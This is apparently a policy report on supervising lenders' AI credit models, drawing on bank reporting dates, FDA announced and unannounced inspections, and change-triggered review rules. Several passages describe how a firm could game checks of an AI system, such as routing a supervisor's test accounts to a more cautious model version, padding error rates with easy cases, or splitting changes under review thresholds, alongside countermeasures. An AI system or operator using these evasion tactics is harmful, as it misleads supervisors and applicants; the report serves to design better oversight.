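The Federal Reserve proposed daily averages for nine measures in July 2023, and its plans for the capital surcharge were still under debate three years later. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that the largest US banks disagreed about a proposed change to how the surcharge treats short-term funding. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change, while JPMorganChase and Bank of America raised concerns. By 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

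### Past dates, averages and surprise dates for AI

Supervisors could adapt all three remedies to a lender that adds reviewers just before an examination or tests its credit model on the day it performs best.

Suppose examiners visit the lender every March. In March 2028 they could pick ten days at random from the past year and ask which version of the model was running on each, with what settings, and how many of its decisions staff reviewed. If the lender had switched off human review on 60 days of the year, the ten picks would have about an 83% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 16% for a single surprise visit on a random day. The supervisor can therefore keep a fixed visit date, which is convenient for both sides, and still be able to check any day of the year. The same request can also test whether the lender's records are genuine.

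If examiners also rerun an old version, they should choose the date and the test cases afterwards, so that the lender cannot pick a favorable day or tune the model to the cases. They should run each case several times because a language model may respond differently each time.

Banks in 1963 struggled to reconstruct figures for a past day, so a lender should have to keep its AI model's old versions, settings and logs from the start. If a vendor runs the model, the lender's contract should require the vendor to keep them.

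A supervisor could average figures over all of a model's use during the year instead of using only the week of the examination. Suppose staff normally review 2% of the model's decisions but review 20% in the examination week. A report for that week shows 20%, while an average over the year shows about 2.3% if the number of decisions is the same every week. The supervisor could average error rates, complaints and response times in the same way.

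An average can hide a bad week, which matters more for loan applicants than for a repo book. If the model wrongly refuses 10% of applicants in one week and 1% in every other week, the yearly average is still below 1.2%. The lender should therefore also report its worst week. It should average each model version's results separately, so that good results from an old version don't hide faults in the new one.

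Lenders might also find an equivalent of the circular deposits. If a model makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 real decisions, its error rate is 3%. If the lender then runs another 10,000 easy applications that nobody needed decided, and the model makes no mistakes on them, the rate falls to 1.5%. The supervisor therefore has to define which decisions count and check that real applicants were waiting for them.

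Averages work only for things the lender records all the time. A lender cannot average an expensive safety test that it runs once a year, so a past date chosen afterwards suits such a test better.

**Surprise dates.** A supervisor could send test applications to a lender's live system on a day the lender does not expect. This is useful for conduct that leaves no reliable log. But if the supervisor tests one lender in June and another in October, it may mistake a vendor's update in August for a difference between the two lenders. It would do better to test all lenders that use the same vendor on the same surprise day.

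Supervisors could also take the same measurement on a surprise day and again on an expected day soon afterwards, as happened by accident in December 1962. If the lender has not changed its model in between, a large improvement suggests that it prepared for the expected day. A single lender might improve by chance, so the comparison is more useful across many lenders, as it was across the hundred largest banks.

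None of the three remedies applies to results that companies publish by choice. An AI developer can advertise a test score from whichever version and day it likes, just as banks in 1963 advertised their 31 December deposits. A supervisor that collects better figures should therefore publish them where customers will see them, or the flattering figures will remain the best known.

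## Deciding whether to give notice: evidence from FDA inspections

Once a supervisor has chosen an inspection date, it has to decide whether to tell the firm. For decades, the FDA usually arrived at American drug plants without warning but told most foreign plants weeks ahead.

### Three kinds of inspection

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes three main kinds of FDA drug inspection. In a preapproval inspection, investigators check that the data in a new drug's application are genuine and that the plant can make the drug properly. In a surveillance inspection, they check a plant whose drugs are already on the market. In a for-cause inspection, they follow up on a specific concern, such as a complaint. For the lender in the running example, the equivalents would be a review before it releases its credit model, a routine examination, and a visit after an incident.

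A plant can guess roughly when its next surveillance inspection is due, even though the FDA schedules these inspections by risk. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), the agency had about 4,200 plants on its list for fiscal year 2020 and capacity for 1,500 inspections. It reserved 450 of these for plants it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, and gave the rest to the plants with the highest risk scores. A plant that has gone almost five years without an inspection can therefore expect one soon.

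In December 2019, GAO told Congress that domestic inspections were almost always unannounced. Investigators who travelled from the United States took part in 90% of inspections in India and 75% in China, and they generally gave foreign plants about 12 weeks' notice. Staff at the FDA's offices in those two countries gave five days or less, and in India sometimes only 30 minutes. These figures are officials' estimates, because until June 2020 the FDA's database had no field for recording whether an inspection was announced.

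The FDA announces some inspections mainly so that the right records and people will be available. Sweeney (2025) explained in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* that for inspections abroad, the agency also has to arrange visas, travel, translators and access, and keep its staff safe.

### What a plant can change before the visit

GAO interviewed 18 investigators who had inspected foreign plants, and 14 of them saw drawbacks in giving notice. A plant with 12 weeks' warning can clean its buildings and write new operating procedures, but it has more trouble hiding what its computers have recorded. Investigators said they could still find serious problems at announced inspections by checking when someone had created, changed or deleted an electronic record.

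In *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022) compared 2,929 announced and 828 unannounced routine inspections of Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants. Inspectors found faults that could make food unsafe or mislead consumers in 16.4% of the unannounced inspections and 6.7% of the announced ones. As in the Las Vegas restaurants, the gap was widest for problems that staff could fix quickly.

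| What inspectors checked | Failed when unannounced | Failed when announced | Ratio (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene in food storage | 5.0% | 0.6% | 9.2 |
| Staff's protective clothing | 0.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| Cleanliness and order of the premises | 3.6% | 0.8% | 4.5 |
| Maintenance of the premises | 4.8% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | 5.3% | 2.4% | 2.2 |

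A manager can tidy a storeroom in a morning but cannot honestly produce results for a test that nobody ran last month. Plants are also slow to correct faults in sampling and testing, and had not corrected 49% of them when inspectors came back to check.

Inspectors did not choose at random which plants to inspect without notice, so notice may not explain the whole gap. Dairies, which had the fewest faults, made up 23% of the announced inspections but only 11% of the unannounced ones. Reweighting the unannounced inspections to the same mix of plants as the announced ones lowers the overall ratio only from 2.4 to about 2.2. Kosola and colleagues also left out plants with a poor grade at their previous inspection, but inspectors may still have saved their surprise visits for plants they distrusted.

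The sampling figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose notice does nothing to improve a plant's record of tests. Then the sampling ratio of 2.2 would exist only because the plants inspected without notice were worse. If they were worse to the same degree in everything, notice would account for the remaining factor of about four in the storage ratio (9.2 / 2.2).

Inspectors also checked different things depending on whether the visit was announced. They checked sampling and tests at 37% of announced inspections but only 23% of unannounced ones, and checked protective clothing more often at unannounced ones. This may be because records are easier to review when the person who keeps them is expecting the inspector. A supervisor that switches entirely to surprise visits could therefore learn less about testing, even if it learns more about things like protective clothing.

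### The trials in India and China

In January 2014 the FDA began a trial in India that cut notice of inspections to one business day or less. According to Newsweek (2019), people in the FDA's India office had been leaking information to drug companies, so the official who organised the visits hid the dates from some staff by booking investigators' travel through the US embassy.

The FDA ended the trial in August 2015. According to GAO's 2022 report, the agency's reasons were that it had no sufficient protocol or criteria for evaluating the trial and needed to analyse the data collected so far. Investigators had found misconduct during the visits, but without a well-planned comparison it is hard to tell how much of it they would have found anyway. The FDA did keep one useful change, which was to stop involving plants in investigators' travel arrangements.

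When the FDA planned a new pilot, GAO urged it to set measurable objectives and decide in advance what data to collect and how to analyse them. GAO also recommended assessing whether the approach would work on a larger scale and keeping the people affected informed. The FDA adopted all five recommendations and started the pilot in India in March 2022, later adding China. It plans about 250 unannounced inspections and 250 announced ones. "Unannounced" includes visits with up to 72 hours' notice, and some plants get less than an hour, while plants in the announced group get at least eight weeks.

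This is a much better design, but three problems could make the results hard to interpret.

The pilot may be too small to detect a moderate effect on serious findings. If 11% of announced inspections produced such findings, comparing 250 of them with 250 unannounced inspections would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 20%, but only about a 25% chance of detecting an increase to 15%. The FDA will learn more by also counting lesser violations, which are far more common.

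The FDA has also been slower to start the announced inspections, having begun only 32 by May 2024, compared with 110 unannounced ones. If it carries out most of the announced inspections later, other changes at the plants in the meantime could be mistaken for effects of notice.

Finally, the FDA sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection in the pilot, for safety. Most inspections used to have one. Two people will probably find more problems than one would, so the announced inspections also need two for a fair comparison.

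### Expansion before the results

In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand its use of unannounced inspections at foreign plants. Its announcement, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), quotes Commissioner Martin Makary calling the old practice a "double standard". The FDA had not yet finished its pilot. Five months later the pilot was about 61% complete and the FDA was still evaluating it, according to Sweeney.

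The agency has since reported that its India and China offices are making a larger share of their inspections unannounced. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by Miller and Zeta, reports that this share rose from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the first part of fiscal year 2026 at the India office, and from 19% to 61% at the China office. These two offices carried out only about 11% of foreign drug inspections in 2019, so the figures may not represent inspections by investigators who fly in from the United States. Miller and Zeta call unannounced inspections a more effective tool, but they give no figures on what investigators found with and without notice.

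The FDA did not need a finished study to justify ending the double standard, which is a reasonable aim in itself. But as it stops announcing inspections, it has fewer announced ones left for comparison. A supervisor that wants to know whether notice matters should compare announced and unannounced inspections before it changes the rule for everyone.

### Serious problems "more than twice as often"

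The FDA also said in its announcement that, across all the products it regulates, it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, despite the warning foreign firms receive. For drugs alone, the rates in GAO's 2022 report were similar. From fiscal year 2018 to 2020, 244 of 2,286 foreign inspections (10.7%) found problems serious enough for regulatory action, compared with 203 of 1,812 domestic ones (11.2%).

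Neither comparison measures the effect of notice, because the plants are different. FDA investigators reported serious findings in about 10.7% of foreign drug inspections. That figure is consistent with notice hiding nothing, but also with notice hiding half of all serious cases, in which case the true share would be about 21%.

Foreign and domestic inspections also differ in ways unrelated to notice. Investigators from the United States often had to fit two or three foreign inspections into a three-week trip, with little flexibility to stay longer if they found something suspicious. Many relied on interpreters the plant supplied. Both constraints would make problems harder to find abroad, even at an unannounced inspection.

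A simple comparison of inspections before and during the pandemic can be very misleading about the effect of notice. From July 2020 the FDA announced all its inspections, including domestic ones. The share of drug inspections with serious findings rose from 13% in fiscal year 2019 to 30% in 2021, though notice alone should have made such findings rarer. By then the FDA was carrying out few routine inspections, and a larger share of its visits were to plants where it already suspected a problem.

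To isolate the effect of notice, a supervisor has to decide by lottery which firms receive it. It should run a separate lottery for each group of firms with similar risk, and use the same number of inspectors and the same checklist for every visit.

### When surprise finds nothing extra

Surprise seems to have made little difference to what inspectors found in hospitals. Many hospitals undergo accreditation, in which outside surveyors check them against safety standards. The main American accreditor began making unannounced visits in 2006, and Australia has required short-notice assessments since July 2023. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* that a Danish trial by Ehlers and colleagues found unannounced surveys no more effective than announced ones at detecting quality problems.

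This is some evidence against assuming that the Finnish result applies everywhere. Hospitals do try to manage announced visits. Scanlan and colleagues describe some that put their most compliant staff on duty and plan the surveyors' timetable to avoid weak spots. But a hospital may find it hard to fix a poor infection-prevention system in a few weeks, just as a food plant cannot quickly repair its testing record. If surveyors mostly assess such systems, giving notice does less to help hospitals hide problems.

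The Danish trial did not examine whether unannounced visits changed hospitals' safety culture. Such visits could still be worthwhile if the chance of one made hospitals take more care all year, even if surveyors found no more faults than on announced visits. Makofske found more violations in kitchens after a period of prearranged video inspections, which suggests that kitchens may take less care when they expect notice.

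### Inspectors who keep coming back

A firm can also prepare for a familiar inspector, even if it doesn't know the inspection date. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Cuddy and colleagues warned of "complacency arising from repeat visits by the same inspector" at drug plants. An investigator who has visited before may trust the plant's staff too readily or check the same areas again, and the staff learn which questions to expect.

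Experience has benefits too. One investigator told GAO that on a short foreign trip, an investigator might start with the area that had problems last time, a sensible way to check whether the plant fixed them. Rotation also requires many qualified investigators. In June 2024, 36% of the investigators in the FDA's main pool were not yet experienced enough to inspect foreign plants alone.

An AI supervisor will probably have even fewer specialists. It could send an examiner who knows the lender along with a new one, and let the new examiner choose the test cases. If the new examiner regularly finds faults that the returning examiner missed in the same records, the supervisor should rotate its staff more often.

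### The costs of surprise

Surprise visits sometimes fail. During the first phase of the new pilot in India, investigators arrived at one plant that had gone out of business and another whose staff said they were not ready for an inspection. At two others, a regulator from another country was already there. The FDA sent the investigators from the two failed visits to other plants the next day, so it lost little time.

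Staffing is a larger problem. If an unannounced inspection needs two investigators and an announced one needs only one, the FDA can make half as many inspections with the same staff. Unannounced inspections would then have to find more than twice as many problems per visit to detect more problems overall. The Finnish ratio of 2.2 to 2.4 would barely exceed that, although surprise may also deter violations between visits. The FDA had about 200 drug inspectors in March 2026 and planned to hire 45 more (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*).

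Most of the FDA's costs would be much smaller for a supervisor that tests AI remotely.

| Cost of surprise | At a foreign drug plant | For a lender's AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and safety | Long flights, visas, sometimes escorts and a second investigator | None for a remote test |
| Absent staff | Nobody may be there to explain a process | Matters for interviews but not for tests |
| Missing records | Staff may need days to find paper files | Small if the system keeps logs automatically; larger if a vendor holds them |
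| Access | The plant may be closed, or not making the product that day | The supervisor needs accounts and permissions, which it can arrange long before any test |
| Translation | Investigators may depend on the plant's interpreter | Examiners may depend on the lender's engineers to retrieve and explain data |

If the lender's engineers write every database query for the examiners, they can influence what the examiners see, much as a plant's interpreter can (last row). Examiners should therefore be able to search the logs themselves.

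### What the FDA learned from remote checks

During the pandemic the FDA checked many plants remotely, and its experience shows what legal powers a remote AI test would need. The agency can require a drug plant to send records, and in fiscal year 2021 it conducted nearly 600 reviews of such records to gather information it would normally collect at an inspection. It used live video and screen-sharing only nine times in three years.

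Investigators saw only what the plant's camera showed, as in Maricopa County's video inspections. Plants could refuse to take part, and if one declined to point the camera at a piece of equipment, the FDA could not punish it as it could for obstructing an inspection in person. All nine video evaluations concerned a product that needed the FDA's approval or emergency authorisation, so the plants had a good reason to cooperate. A lender whose model is already in use has no such reason, so a supervisor needs a legal right to test live systems without asking permission each time.

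FDA officials told GAO that remote assessments saved travel time but otherwise took about as long as inspections. All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances.

AI is better suited to remote testing because much of what a supervisor wants to check is how the software behaves. A supervisor can send the same 500 loan applications to a lender's model from anywhere and compare the decisions. But if the supervisor always uses an account in its own name, the lender could skew the results by sending those applications to a more cautious version of the model or to its best reviewers.

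The supervisor should send some tests through channels that look like ordinary customer channels, and later match them against the lender's logs to confirm which version answered. It also has to keep the tests secret from vendors. If it asks a vendor to set up the test accounts, it may repeat the FDA's experience with its India office.

### Giving notice of some things and not others

A supervisor can set different notice rules for different parts of an inspection. For a review before release, notice is usually harmless and often helpful. Three of GAO's 18 investigators said announcing an inspection can help, for example by giving a plant time to gather the documents and staff needed for a preapproval inspection. The lender likewise needs its testers present.

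For a routine examination, the supervisor could announce the interviews and keep the tests secret. In the running example, it might send its test applications on an unannounced day before writing to the lender in January to say that examiners will visit in March. It could then repeat the tests in March and compare the results, as with the two sets of bank figures from December 1962.

The supervisor can also use the letter to test whether notice changes how much the lender reviews. Suppose the lender's staff reviewed 2% of the model's decisions in the month before the letter and 8% in the month after it. The increase might have another cause, such as a surge in difficult applications. But if the supervisor sends letters to many lenders on randomly chosen dates, and the share of decisions reviewed rises soon after each letter, notice is the most likely cause. This test, too, depends on logs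 that lenders cannot edit.

The case for unannounced inspections is much stronger after an incident. A drug plant needs time to clean a contaminated room, while a lender may be able to replace a faulty model or restore an old setting within minutes. The supervisor should not keep its visit secret to prevent that repair, because the lender should make it if applicants are being harmed. If lenders already have to keep old versions, settings and logs, examiners can arrive without notice to check that the faulty version was kept.

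## Reviewing an AI system when it changes

The lender's vendor replaces the underlying AI model every May and at other times, so a version that examiners test in late April will be replaced within weeks. More frequent visits help only a little, because the vendor picks the replacement dates and may not tell anyone in advance.

A change-triggered review starts when the system changes, whatever the date. If the lender moves its release from November to April, the review moves too, so the delay no longer gives the lender eleven months without scrutiny. But the lender can avoid a review by arguing that a change is too small to count, so the supervisor has to define carefully which changes trigger one.

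### Setting up the trigger

A supervisor can list the kinds of change that need a review, such as a new underlying model, a new use, or the removal of human reviewers. Examiners can easily check a log of changes against such a list. But the list will require reviews of some harmless changes, and it may not cover a one-line edit to the model's instructions that reverses hundreds of decisions.

Alternatively, the supervisor can measure the effect of each update. It might require a review whenever the error rate on a set of test applications moves by more than 2 percentage points. The lender then has to test every update, and the supervisor has to specify how large the test must be. Suppose an update raises the true error rate from 3% to 6%. If the lender tests each version on a separate sample of 500 applications, it has about a one-in-five chance of measuring a rise of 2 points or less. With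 5,000 applications, the chance is below 1%. The supervisor should also require the lender to report every test it runs. Otherwise, the lender could repeat a small test until it gets a result that avoids a review.

The lender usually has to decide first whether a change meets the trigger, because it learns of the change before the supervisor does. It also has an interest in the answer, so it should log every change, including those it considered too small, and give its reasons. Examiners can sample the log and overrule the lender.

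During the review, the lender would normally keep using the old version. This is possible only if the vendor still offers it, so the contract should guarantee that both versions are available for at least as long as a typical review. Otherwise, the lender could try the new version on a small share of applications and have staff check every refusal.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In 2022 Congress gave device manufacturers a way to get approval for future changes before making them. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, their risks, and how it will test them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

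The manufacturer must set the pass mark for each change in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and abandon the update.

In one hypothetical example from the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance, an AI system warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the system to reduce false alarms. The retrained version needs no new submission if it detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original, within a margin set in the plan. If the retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability.

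In another example, software that analyses skin lesions may run on additional smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications. Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients, would require a new submission. Even a planned change can require one. One manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to apply again because it must judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan.

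The plan should contain a limited number of specific changes, which must keep the device within its intended use, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

A similar plan would suit a lender that retrains its own credit model each quarter on new repayment records. It would suit a vendor's replacement model less well, because in November the lender cannot describe what the vendor will supply in May. The lender could commit in advance to the tests that any replacement must pass, but the FDA also expects a description of the change.

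### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new, and needs a new conformity assessment, after a "substantial modification". This is a change to its intended purpose or another change that may affect its compliance with the Act. Recital 128 gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples of the second kind.

A system that continues to learn while in use can change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and covered them in its first assessment. The definition in Article 3(23) of the Act also excludes other changes that the provider foresaw or planned in that assessment. This is similar to the FDA's approach, except that providers of credit-scoring systems may assess their own conformity, so they could write a generous plan for future changes without outside approval.

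The Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies preparing for the Act complains that the vague definition leaves organisations uncertain. Replacing the model underneath a credit system seems at least as significant as changing its software architecture, so it would probably count unless the provider had planned for it. It is much less clear whether rewriting the model's instructions would count.

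Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) have looked for a measurable way to decide a related question, which is when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. They propose comparing the two versions' capabilities or individual answers, or using indirect measures of how much someone altered the model.

Comparing individual answers would also help with credit models, because an average error rate can hide large changes. Suppose 10% of applicants are self-employed. If an update raises their error rate by 9 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 1, the overall rate stays the same. A supervisor should therefore set a trigger for each important group of applicants, and another for the share of test decisions that differ between versions.

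### Revalidation after a change to a bank model

US bank guidance leaves the decision to validate a changed model again almost entirely to the bank. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, which does not cover generative or agentic AI, sets no point at which a bank must do so. A bank can skip another validation if it considers the update minor. CRA recommends that banks rarely use a model before validating it and that, when they do, they set a deadline for resolving any problems.

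European rules are much more precise for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) contains draft amendments that keep a three-tier system. A bank needs permission for a material change. It must announce a less important change two months ahead, which gives the supervisor time to object or reclassify it. It can report the smallest changes afterwards.

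Under the draft, fundamental redesigns, such as a switch from a simple linear model to a neural network, are always material. Most other changes are material only if they lower the bank's overall risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or the risk-weighted assets covered by the model by at least 15%. These thresholds protect the bank's capital, so a credit model could become much less fair to applicants without crossing either of them.

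| Rules | What requires a review | Who decides first | What passes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | A significant change that is outside the plan or does not follow its methods | Manufacturer | Planned changes that pass the planned tests |
| EU AI Act | A new purpose, or a change that may affect compliance | Provider | Changes planned and assessed in advance, and changes that do not affect compliance |
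| US bank guidance | No fixed trigger | Bank | Any change the bank considers too small to revalidate |
| EU capital models (draft) | A fundamental redesign, or a large enough fall in risk-weighted assets | Bank, but the supervisor can reclassify | Smaller changes, with two months' notice or a report afterwards |

### Splitting a large change into small ones

Suppose the supervisor requires a review when an update changes the error rate of the lender's model by more than 2 percentage points. The model starts with an error rate of 3%, and the lender makes four updates that each add 1.5 points. No single update triggers a review, yet the error rate reaches 9%. If the lender decides 10,000 applications a month, its monthly mistakes rise from 300 to 900.

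The lender may not have planned this. If four vendor updates each made the model slightly worse, staff who compared each version only with the previous one could miss the total decline.

The supervisor can close the gap by limiting the cumulative change since the last review:

review if |error rate of the new version − error rate of the last reviewed version| > 2 points

| Update | Error rate | Change from previous version | Change from last reviewed version | Review under the cumulative limit? |
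|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | No |
| Second | 6.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | Yes |
| Third | 7.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points, if the second passed | No |
| Fourth | 9.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | Yes |

Now the lender cannot release the second update without a review. No unreviewed version can be more than 2 points from the last reviewed one, however many updates the lender makes.

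The error rate could still reach 9% if the reviewers approved both the second and the fourth updates, because each approval resets the comparison. Reviewers should therefore also see how much the model has changed from the original version. The FDA expects manufacturers with a change plan to test a modified device against both the original and the most recent version. For devices without a plan, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare the changed device with the last version the agency cleared, which in effect covers all the changes since that clearance.

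EU law already forbids banks from splitting one material change to a capital model into several smaller ones. Under the EBA draft, a bank also has to add up related modifications to the same model before it applies the thresholds. But if a change takes longer than a year to introduce, the bank may assess its parts separately, as long as this makes the work more efficient and the bank notifies the supervisor of its plan. Without that notice, a bank could easily split a change by introducing it slowly.

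A cumulative limit is simpler to enforce than a ban on splitting updates. The supervisor only needs the error rates of the last reviewed version and the new one, measured on the same kind of applications, and does not have to show that four updates were really one.

### Whether triggers delay fixes

The main objection to change-triggered review is that it makes repairs slower and more expensive, while a firm that leaves a fault alone has no change to submit. Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a manufacturer that modifies a device to mitigate a known risk will probably need a new 510(k), the notification required for many devices before sale.

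There is some evidence of delay at European banks. The EBA reports that the number of material changes strained supervisors and, together with the supervisors' approval procedures, unduly delayed improvements to models. Handling banks' requests also took time that supervisors could have spent investigating risks that the supervisors had found themselves. The EBA does not measure the delays, but it responded to the problem by proposing that fewer changes should need permission.

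This could be worse for AI, because if 500 lenders use the same vendor's model, one replacement could trigger 500 reviews. The supervisor could save a lot of work by testing the replacement once and having each lender test it only with its own settings and customers.

Exemptions solve part of the problem. Updates that only strengthen a device's cybersecurity, without affecting its performance, generally need no new 510(k), according to the Digital Medicine Society. RAPS reported that an earlier FDA draft applied the same rule to changes that only return a device to its most recently cleared specifications. A lender could likewise be allowed to return to its last reviewed version at any time, which is often the fastest repair, unless that version has a known security flaw.

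Notice requirements can also depend on whether a change loosens or tightens controls. Under the EBA's draft, a bank has to give advance notice if it makes its tests of a capital model more lenient, but can report afterwards if it makes them stricter. By the same logic, the lender could add human reviewers immediately and tell the supervisor later, but would have to give notice before removing them.

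Some urgent fixes will not fit any exemption. If the model is wrongly refusing applicants, the lender should release the fix at once and have it reviewed within, say, two weeks. The fix should still count towards the cumulative limit. The review is worthwhile because fixes can cause new faults. In its 2017 guidance, for example, the FDA warns that an operating system upgrade may unintentionally affect other software in a device. The review deadline also discourages firms from labelling ordinary updates as urgent.

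The objection is therefore a good argument against making every change wait for approval, but a much weaker one against a rule that delays only large changes and lets urgent repairs go first.

### When frontier developers report on risk

Frontier developers often publish a system card when they release a model, describing its risks, test results and safeguards, much like the transparency report that Illinois will require. Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In these reports, the company assesses the overall risk from its models and gives its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them.

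A report published at release can come after a long period of use inside the company. Suppose a developer's engineers start using a new model in January and the public gets it in June. The system card appears five months after the engineers started using the model, and if the developer never releases the model, it may never publish one.

A report every three to six months could cover the model sooner. But Anthropic's Risk Reports have to include an internal model only when the company determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic makes that decision itself, much as the lender decides whether an update is large enough to review. A developer can also release a model the day after a report, when the next one may be six months away, so a system card is still useful.

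A supervisor could cover both gaps by requiring an assessment before a model's first substantial use, inside or outside the company, and again at least every six months. The supervisor would have to define "substantial" by what the model can do, for example whether it can change the company's code or run for hours unattended.

Outside review would make these self-assessments more credible. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

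Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on catastrophic risks, so even a good risk report would give the lender little information about its credit decisions. A new model could pose no greater risk of catastrophe than its predecessor and still wrongly reject more self-employed applicants. The lender has to test for that itself each time the vendor replaces the model.

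## Testing whether AI releases are timed to avoid inspection

Firms have much less reason to plan releases around an inspection if each change triggers a review. But bank examiners still inspect on a schedule, so a supervisor may want to know whether firms time their AI releases to avoid scrutiny. No published study compares the dates of AI releases with the dates of inspections, and no deployer, examiner or whistleblower appears to have said publicly that a firm moved a release for this reason.

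Nursing homes relax after inspections and banks shrink for reporting dates, so it is plausible that lenders time AI releases to avoid inspection. But a nursing home can change its rosters every week, while a lender that delays a credit model for five months loses whatever the model would have earned. Lenders also have little to avoid so far. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI mainly to gather facts and had not required specific practices.

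### Five ways a schedule could move a release

| What the firm does | What a supervisor would see | Innocent explanation that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Launches just after an inspection | Many releases in the next quarter, some ahead of plan | Examiners found faults, and the firm released fixes |
| Holds a finished system back until the inspection is over | Few releases before the inspection, and systems that passed their last test long before use | Staff were busy with examiners, or the new budget year started after the inspection |
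| Launches before a rule takes effect | A rise in launches before the date and a fall after it | Firms were spending their budgets before the year ended |
| Uses a system internally first | Months of internal use before a public release or safety report | The firm was testing the system on its own staff before customers |
| Buys from a vendor that nobody inspects | More bought systems, especially for uses that examiners ask about | The vendor's system was better, or the firm could not hire engineers |

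Launching early and holding back both produce a rise in releases after an inspection. To tell them apart, the supervisor needs to know when each system was ready. If the lender's credit model passed its last test in October 2026 but went into use in April 2027, just after the March examination, the lender held it back. If the project plan scheduled the model for July 2027 but the lender released it in April, the lender launched early.

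The dates alone don't show whether a lender delayed a model to avoid inspection. The engineers who launch the model may also have to answer examiners' questions, so the lender might stop all software releases for a few weeks. A supervisor can check this by looking at releases that don't interest examiners, such as a website redesign. If the lender delayed those too, its staff were probably just busy.

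Examiners' findings can also change what a bank does next. Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that a rating one grade tougher than predicted reduced a bank's assets by 5.9% and raised its capital ratios by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. A lender might therefore release a corrected model in April because examiners found a fault in March, which is what a supervisor should want.

Sometimes an AI provider's decision to retire a model determines when a company must release a replacement. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), providers' stated notice periods for retiring models range from none to six months, and providers do not always keep to them. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down one version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A lender using that version had three months to release a replacement, regardless of where the lender was in its inspection cycle.

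### Launching before a rule applies

The best-documented incentive to time a release comes from the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, enacting the provisional deal to delay the duties for high-risk systems. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its new deadline is exempt from those duties until its design changes significantly.

Under the regulation's recitals, whether a system is exempt from the new requirements depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market, so one early sale can exempt later units. A company could sell one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and thousands more in 2028 without meeting the requirements, as long as it left the design unchanged.

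The amended Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, offers different benefits for different kinds of AI.

| Kind of AI | Cut-off date | Benefit of launching earlier |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated |
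| High-risk systems listed by use, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 | The same |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, interviewed several people who expected companies to take advantage of the delay. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that companies would have the most reason to rush out the riskiest systems, because those have the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. These are informed predictions from April 2026, and nobody can yet count the launches just before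 the deadline because it is still a year away.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, six days too late for the two-year grace period given to general-purpose models released before the 2025 cut-off. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, includes a timeline compiled with an AI model's help. According to that timeline, the outside evaluator METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, the last day OpenAI could have released the model and still qualified.

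This is weak evidence against a rush, since it concerns one model and an earlier release would have protected OpenAI from fines for about one extra year, not two. The Commission could not fine providers of such models until August 2026 anyway.

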